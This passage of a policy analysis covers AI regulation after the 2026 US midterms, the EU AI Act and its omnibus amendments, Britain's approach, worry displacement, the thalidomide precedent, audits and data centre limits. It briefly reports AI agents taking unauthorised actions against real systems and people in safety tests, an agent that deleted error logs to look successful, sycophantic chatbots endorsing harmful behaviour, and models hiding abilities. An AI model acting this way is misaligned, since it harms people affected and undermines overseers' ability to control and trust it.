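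The polls also covered different subjects. Cygnal offered AI as an option, while the exit polls asked about data centres, which many voters may see as an issue of household bills or land. Cygnal's *Poll* (2026), published in August by Buchanan's own firm, had listed data centres and distrust among the forces shaping the electorate.

Neither type of question measures how many votes changed. If 1 percent of voters had switched from Republicans to Democrats over AI, the margin would have moved by two points, enough to decide a close race. But many of the people who named AI would probably have voted the same way regardless. In the exit polls, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted for their own party. The Hart survey measures which party voters preferred on the subject, and a party can gain on that measure simply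 because voters have come to like it better in general.

Lundry calls this an election about affordability in which data centres were the part voters could see. That is the most plausible reading of these polls. A better test would be whether Republicans lost more support in districts with a proposed data centre than in similar districts without one.

Without waiting for such a test, Greg Abbott, who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, who won in Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Few of the congressional staff Punchbowl News surveyed in the spring expected the subject to matter much to voters. If the advertisements and the results changed their minds, the election may affect AI law even if AI as an issue changed few votes.

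### What each view can claim

Opinion has changed so quickly that it looks like an availability cascade, and Reason calls it a "moral panic". Data centres are also easier to see, and so easier to target, than a model's hidden behaviour. But higher bills and noise are ordinary local problems, and people can object to them without exaggerating any danger. Whether the reaction is a panic depends on how much data centres actually raise bills, which the polls can't measure.

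Those who defend distrust have better evidence in the data centre votes than in the history of the frontier laws. Voters in both Democratic and Republican areas rejected projects backed by some of the world's richest companies, and in several Ohio towns they overruled their own officials. Distrust of the owners probably made promises of jobs and cheap power less convincing. But these voters might also have rejected a noisy factory owned by a company they admired, so the ballot results can't show how much of the opposition came from distrust and how much from self-interest.

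The results also suggest that organised interests have the most influence when a measure goes through a legislature. No committee can delay a local ballot question, no governor can veto it, and companies can't negotiate an exemption after the campaign begins. Voters almost always chose restrictions in these votes. In state legislatures, where companies could bargain over details and governors could intervene, Maine's moratorium failed and Colorado replaced its discrimination law. Data centres are also unusually easy to put to a direct vote, because a town can refuse permission to build without writing the technical rules it would need to require a safety test on a frontier model.

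Preemption doesn't fit either pattern neatly. The ban failed in the Senate without a public vote, largely because state officials and a few Republicans resisted it. They were also organised interests, but this time they wanted what most voters wanted.

### Congress after the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general override of state AI laws nor a comprehensive AI safety law. When the first draft of the FRONTIER Act appeared in June, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs looked plausible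 before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and can then reject any preemption bill they dislike. Their own proposals include human control of AI weapons, taxes on AI companies and a national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). Passing these will be harder, because they need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

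Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard is possible. A deal would probably require Democrats to accept some limits on state laws in return for federal safety rules. Distrust of AI companies makes that deal difficult for both parties. Democrats would have to explain why they gave up state protections, and Republicans who want a light federal standard have just seen opponents use the 2025 vote against their colleagues.

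## Whether the same pattern holds in the European Union and Britain

The European Union (EU) has a general AI law, but Britain and the US Congress have not passed one. Most people in all three places want AI regulated, so public demand alone can't explain why their laws differ.

The European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* reports that 80 percent of people in the EU want AI development to be carefully regulated, even if this constrains developers. Another 15 percent want as few restrictions as possible, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. The question mentions a downside for developers but none for the respondent. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) describes a YouGov survey of seven EU countries in which between 11 and 20 percent put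 the free development of technology ahead of regulation.

### How the AI Act came to cover frontier models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that would regulate uses of AI. For example, it would impose strict duties on makers of software that screens job applicants, but not on makers of spam filters. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include all frontier models.

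Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, pointed out this gap in August 2021. He has an interest in showing that his organisation was right early, but *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, broadly supports his account. Governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, whose presidency passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI in late 2021 that left most of it unregulated. France then proposed duties for systems that people might put to high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency made those duties stricter.

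OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a week before the Council settled its position. Specialists and officials therefore put general-purpose AI into the draft before most voters had used it, much as Kingdon's account predicts.

ChatGPT still changed the law considerably. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter, blames it for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* In a major speech in 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI might extinguish humanity. That June the European Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models (large general-purpose models), regardless of how risky their uses were. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch, and its popularity drew attention to AI as a focusing event might have done, although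 it had not caused a disaster.

In October 2023 negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter duties for only the most powerful models. On November 9 France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributes the reversal to pressure from two young European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

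Negotiators reached a compromise that December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks the three governments largely succeeded, because most of the binding obligations Parliament wanted disappeared. But the Act does contain binding duties backed by sanctions, which the governments had opposed. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and test them, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks.

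The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. California's frontier law allows at most $1 million per violation.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must still comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks:

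- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The code links loss of control to misalignment, deception and self-replication, among other causes. This list is much closer to the concerns of risk specialists than to the worries about jobs that dominate polls. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, so specialists had ample opportunity to influence the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026.

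### A ban on nude deepfakes and a delay for everything else

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act before most of it applied. The proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. Providers of these systems were due to start managing risks, keeping records and ensuring human oversight in August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay these requirements until technical standards for meeting them were available.

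Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Commission estimated that postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Consumer and civil liberties groups objected to the package, while industry associations broadly welcomed it.

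The proposal did not mention apps that make fake nude images. Within weeks, people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to undress real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexually explicit images in 11 days, and 20,000 images of child sexual abuse (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny*).

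CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy* reports that 57 MEPs from across the political spectrum asked the Commission to ban these apps. But the MEPs leading work on the package left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The Council added a ban on March 13, 2026, and five days later two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9 to do the same. Parliament approved the final package in June.

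| | Fake nude images | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Identifiable people, mostly women and girls | People who may never learn that software influenced a decision about them |
| Commission's proposal | No ban | Delay until standards are ready |
| Final law | Ban from December 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products |

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect less than a year after the scandal (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Most duties for high-risk AI systems, which legislators had agreed in 2024, were delayed by 16 months.

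Politicians also defended the two parts differently. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs in charge of the package, called the ban "something that our citizens expect" in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the Council, presented the simpler rules as a step "towards a more competitive European Union" in a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Public opinion seems to have given politicians a reason to add the ban here, but little reason to keep another rule on schedule.

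EDRi, a civil liberties network, warned in *AI Omnibus deal* that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays. The Commission had proposed the delays before the scandal, so the ban did not cause them. But the ban may have made them easier to pass, since an MEP who voted against the package would also have been voting against protecting women and children.

Some MEPs apparently found that choice uncomfortable. In March, 89 percent of those who voted or formally abstained supported Parliament's negotiating position, but only 65 percent supported the final text in June. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174, while few MEPs switched to voting against it, according to the European Parliament's press releases *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *AI Act*.

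The two parts also faced different opposition. Businesses had lobbied for more time and had a practical reason, since companies struggle to follow rules whose technical standards don't exist yet. Hardly anyone wanted to defend nudification apps. The ban also exempts systems with adequate safeguards, so the makers of general-purpose image generators can keep selling them if they block such pictures. Newman (2026), in *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business*, sees the outcome as a win for companies. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

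Visibility explains only part of the package. Legislators did not postpone the duties on frontier models, even though loss of control has no visible victims. A better explanation is that those duties apply to a few mostly American companies, while the high-risk rules affect many European employers, manufacturers and public bodies.

Many Europeans may not have noticed the Commission's proposal to delay some protections of their digital rights. The Commission had been trying to secure the delay for three months when people in the EU were surveyed in February and March 2026. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51 percent thought their digital rights were well protected, up from 44 percent a year earlier.

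### British demand without a British bill

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but no British law requires developers to submit them. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a general AI bill.

The British public seems to want an AI law. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72 percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in the previous survey. Eighty-eight percent thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful product. Feeling more comfortable with a law is not the same as demanding one, but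 support for a power to stop harmful products comes close to that.

In a statement from his office on November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue this through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles in place before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. His position matches what voters tell pollsters about human control, but it does not yet place any obligations on companies.

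For now Britain depends on companies' cooperation. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the AI Security Institute published tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days, and the government wrote to business leaders. According to an analysis described in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, Britain's response relied on the developer's goodwill, whereas the AI Act gave EU officials a legal basis to seek some oversight if Anthropic planned to release the model in Europe.

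British officials have evidence about loss of control. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

By contrast, Parliament has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. So Parliament, like Congress, has acted on a visible harm and not on frontier models, although punishing individuals who make deepfakes also costs AI companies much less than regulating frontier models would.

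### What European surveys show about trust and risk

In a seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between distrust of technology firms and support for regulation among people who thought AI equally risky.

A German study gives more detail about who wants legal rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in late June 2023, two weeks after the European Parliament voted to regulate foundation models. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from some answers to others that they help to predict. If an answer's "parents" are the answers with arrows pointing to it, the probability of a whole set of answers is

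P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

To see how much one answer, X, matters for another, Y, they calculated what share of the variation in Y it accounts for:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Suppose half of the sample fears that AI will become uncontrollable, and 95 percent of that half wants legal requirements, compared with 75 percent of the other half. Average support is 85 percent, and S is 0.01 / 0.1275, or about 0.08. The fear makes a 20-point difference but accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in support, because most people want legal requirements either way.

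Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements was strongly linked to political orientation and to whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The second link exists partly because the questions overlap, since someone who finds the rules too strict is unlikely to want legal requirements. The researchers also assumed from the start that political views could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so their results do not prove causation.

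A bigger limitation is that the German study's model doesn't include a measure of trust in companies or government. The study can show that ideology matters, but it can't test the effect of distrust, so it doesn't support or contradict the seven-country result. It also found that people learned about the EU's rules mainly if they were already interested in AI and looked for information. Legislators can expect these people to notice a 16-month delay and most others to miss it.

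### What institutions explain

Europeans' opinions changed little between the AI Act and the package that delayed it, so who could put the delay on the agenda probably explains it better. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Supporters of a nudification ban were lucky that the Commission had just opened the AI Act to amendment, because otherwise they might have had to wait for the Act's own review of prohibited practices. People who wanted the high-risk duties to take effect on time could ask MEPs to reject the delay, but they could not keep the Commission from proposing it. In an American state, any legislator can introduce a bill, which helps to explain why states produce so many AI bills that fail.

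Party discipline matters more in Britain. The government controls most of the House of Commons' time, and its MPs usually vote as their leaders ask, so a prime minister who prefers to wait can delay a popular bill without having to veto it. The same discipline would let the government pass a strict law quickly if it changed its mind. No party has a majority in the European Parliament, and McNamara described the committees' text as a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". The need to bargain may help explain why a ban the left wanted ended up in the same law as a delay business wanted.

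Where AI companies are based affects who bears the burden of a rule. No frontier developer, as Schwab and colleagues define the term, has its headquarters in the EU, so European politicians can regulate frontier models with less fear of driving away a leading company. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha, though much smaller than OpenAI or Google in 2023, persuaded governments to reopen a nearly finished agreement. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory with an American owner, and British ministers may worry more about losing investment.

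But the lack of a frontier developer does not by itself lead a jurisdiction to pass strict laws. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without one, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of their provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them legally required developers to evaluate their models. Their prohibitions addressed how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until somebody has caused harm.

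## Whether laws on visible harms help or hinder work on the gravest risks

Laws on chatbots, deepfakes and data centres could hinder work on the gravest risks by using up attention, legislative time and political capital needed for frontier-model laws. They could also help by creating testing duties, regulators and reporting systems that legislators can later extend to more dangerous systems.

At a post-election event that Mills describes, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but thought AI was moving too fast for an issue-by-issue approach. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

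### What a chatbot law could displace

Suppose a committee has time for ten bills, and one of them is about chatbots. That bill displaces the eleventh on the chair's list, which may have nothing to do with AI. The chatbot bill sets back work on frontier models only if the eleventh bill was about them, or if the chair thinks one AI bill a year is enough.

Laws on visible harms may compete with laws on the gravest risks more for political credit than for legislators' time. A politician who has passed a child safety law can claim to have dealt with AI, and few voters will check which risks the law covers. The EU's ban on nudification apps may have made it easier in this way for politicians to postpone other AI rules, though not those for frontier models.

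Laws on visible harms could also draw companies' safety staff away from the gravest risks. The version of California's SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could therefore cost a company $5 million, five times the maximum for one violation of the state's frontier AI law. A company that assigned staff according to possible fines would put them on chatbots first. But a catastrophe would cost a company far more than the fine, so fines are only part of its incentive to prevent one.

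California's legislature did both kinds of work in one year. Lecher reports that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety in one day that September. The same month, he signed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems in general. Legislatures that meet for only a few months and have few staff may find this harder.

### Whether one worry drives out another

Crowding out could also come from the public, if people who worry about one danger worry less about others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending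 on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

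Hoes and Gilardi were responding to critics who say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The crowding-out argument makes the reverse claim, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic ones. Their analysis of distraction focuses on headlines about existential risk, but one of their groups read only about present harms, so other researchers could use the published data to examine the reverse effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, adds that the result doesn't settle how institutions set agendas and distribute funding and regulatory attention.

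Psychologists have studied whether new worries displace old ones mostly by looking at climate change. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so a new threat reduces worry about older ones. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The survey used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Despite the pandemic, three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale.

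Although concern about the climate held steady, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent during it. Tweets about COVID-19 made up only 1.5 percent of the total, so if people had simply added them to their usual tweets, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143 percent. People evidently talked less about the climate. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change also fell across the United States, Italy and China as COVID-19 spread, but worry did not.

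*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed. Paying less attention to a risk may also eventually make people less concerned about it. CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing.

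Some worries may also displace others without being displaced in return. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 with a Lotka-Volterra model, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey. In a common form of the model, a worry x changes over time according to

dx/dt = x(a + bx + cy)

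where y is another worry. If c is negative, y eats into x, and if c is positive, y feeds it. Sotis found that growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, whereas growing concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy.

A teenager's death or a higher electricity bill is an immediate concern, like economic trouble, while loss of control is more like a distant environmental threat. If that analogy holds, Hoes and Gilardi tested the less likely kind of displacement, in which distant risks draw concern away from immediate harms. Their result is little evidence about whether the reverse happens. Still, most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival even after a year of news about chatbots and suicide, so that coverage doesn't seem to have displaced worry about catastrophe. Attention is more likely to run short,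 especially among legislators, who have limited time for hearings.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The US drug law of 1962 is a strong precedent for the stepping-stone argument, because a visible harm led to rules that covered much more than that harm. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Clarke writes in *50 Years* that few people listened, especially in Congress.

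Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. She thought the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill, which was losing momentum. Americans then learned that the company had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. Congress passed the bill unanimously that October.

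Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing safety rules. Yet the new law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It also made them report serious side effects and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1976 Congress also required medical device makers to register and follow quality controls.

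This worked partly because the FDA already existed and had provisions ready to add to Kefauver's bill. More importantly, every new drug went through the same review, so strengthening it after one disaster also protected people from very different dangerous drugs. A chatbot law can have that effect only if it strengthens a process that frontier models also go through.

*Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that most of Kefauver's original provisions on price competition disappeared from the bill. The scandal was about safety, and it did not help him limit the industry's market power. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that child safety laws will lead to limits on AI companies' power.

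The law also had drawbacks. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before it and 15.7 a year in the following decade, a fall of two-thirds, though some of the missing drugs may have been useless. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law a product of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. Legislators who write an AI law after a scandal could similarly entrench a test that misses the next failure.

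### Auditors in California

Audit requirements are the best evidence so far that one AI law can prepare the way for another. In 2025, California legislators removed them from the state's frontier law and from its first chatbot law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gives a possible reason, quoting four trade associations' objection that the auditing industry barely existed and lacked professional standards. CCIA made the same objection in Illinois. As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system.

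SB 1119 changed that for companion chatbots. The July version also required the attorney general to write rules for the auditors. Newsom then signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive, and SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for independent assessments of AI models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the chatbot law's three authors, also wrote the registry bill. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a response to threats from the most powerful systems, so its sponsor was concerned with more than chatbots.

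If chatbot companies give auditors steady work, trade associations will find it harder to argue that nobody is available to audit frontier developers. But a firm that can check parental controls may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Illinois also required frontier audits without waiting for a chatbot law to create a supply of auditors.

California splits much of the work on chatbot harms and frontier AI risks between different offices. Chatbot companies must send annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while frontier developers report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Officials who learn from one kind of report may never see the other. The attorney general enforces both laws, so lessons from one are most likely to carry over to the other in that office.

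### States and sponsors that did both

No state clearly moved from a chatbot law to a frontier law. New York enacted its first chatbot rules in May 2025, and its legislature passed the RAISE Act a month later, too soon for the chatbot rules to have inspired it. California's governor signed the frontier law before the chatbot law. According to Brennen, none of the 14 states that passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 had a full frontier law by July 1, but neither did most other states.

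Alex Bores moved in the opposite direction, from the RAISE Act to New York's stricter chatbot bill. California and New York, the first two states with frontier laws, later passed some of the strictest chatbot laws. That is hard to reconcile with a strong crowding-out effect. A better explanation is that legislatures with interested members and knowledgeable staff pass more AI laws of every kind. It is also early to judge whether chatbot laws lead to laws on graver risks, since most are less than a year old and Congress took 14 years to get from the drug law to the device law.

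### What each rule would do about the gravest risks

A chatbot law could reduce grave risks directly, even if it never leads to another law. The table lists the likely direct effect of each kind of rule, based on how the rule works, because nobody has yet measured these effects.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse for mass harm | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must say they are AI | Almost none | Almost none | None |
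| Self-harm procedures | Very little | Almost none | None |
| Limits on flattery | Some, if developers change how they train models | None | Very little |
| Risk assessment before release | Little, unless it covers the underlying model | Little, unless it covers weapons and cyberattacks | Little |
| Independent audits | Depends on what auditors test | Depends on what auditors test | Mixed |
| Limits on data centres | Uncertain | Uncertain | Could favour companies that already own computing capacity |

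Disclosure rules inform users without changing how the model behaves. They could make people harder to manipulate, but anyone running a manipulation campaign would ignore the rules. A company can also meet a legal duty to address self-harm without changing the model's own tendencies, by adding a separate filter that recognises dangerous conversations and shows a crisis number.

Of the laws on visible harms, limits on chatbot flattery come closest to addressing misalignment. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 explains that chatbots become sycophantic because people reward agreeable answers during training. It cites a study in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. The agent that learned to delete error logs went wrong in the same way, because its training rewarded the appearance of success. Learning to train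 a model without this fault would teach a company something useful about more capable systems.

Users can see flattery in a transcript, but a model that deceives its developers may leave less obvious evidence. SB 1119 also puts its duties on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. An operator that rents its model from another company can add filters but often can't retrain the model. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other governance bodies.

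Risk assessment before release has more potential because it makes a company stop and look for danger. A version of SB 1119 summarised by CalMatters Digital Democracy required an assessment before an operator released a new or substantially modified chatbot. But the operator had to look for risks to children, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon to an adult could pass. The duty also began at release, and a misaligned agent could do harm earlier, while working inside the company that built it.

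Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Legislators could extend the chatbot duty to cover these dangers, but they would have to replace nearly all of its tests.

Audits could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. They let the state check what a powerful company says about itself, although SB 1119 keeps the audit reports confidential. But they also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $500,000 audit would take 5 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 million a year and 0.001 percent at one that earns $50 billion. The American Innovators Network made a similar objection to SB 1119 on behalf of startups.

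### Whether data centre limits slow AI down

Limits on data centres could slow the growth of computing power, move it elsewhere or do neither. Many of the 2026 state laws only make data centres pay the cost of their electricity. Those laws may have little effect on construction, and could make it easier by reducing local opposition.

A moratorium could have more effect, but less than the amount of blocked construction suggests. Suppose computing capacity would double in a year from 100 units to 200, and a moratorium stops 40 of the new units. Capacity reaches 160 instead. If it keeps doubling at the same annual rate, it reaches 200 after another

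log₂(200 / 160) ≈ 0.32 years

or about four months. If developers build 30 of the 40 units in other places, the delay is only about one month.

Even a real delay helps with misalignment only if researchers or legislators use the time well. Companies short of computing power might also cut safety research, or serve fewer customers to keep training larger models. The effect on misuse depends largely on where the computers go. A data centre that moves from Ohio to Indiana stays under the same federal law, but one that moves abroad may be harder for American officials to inspect and easier for a hostile government to reach.

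Scarcity would also make existing data centres more valuable. The largest AI companies own or rent many of them and can outbid newcomers for the rest. A town that votes against a data centre because it distrusts these companies could therefore slightly strengthen their position.
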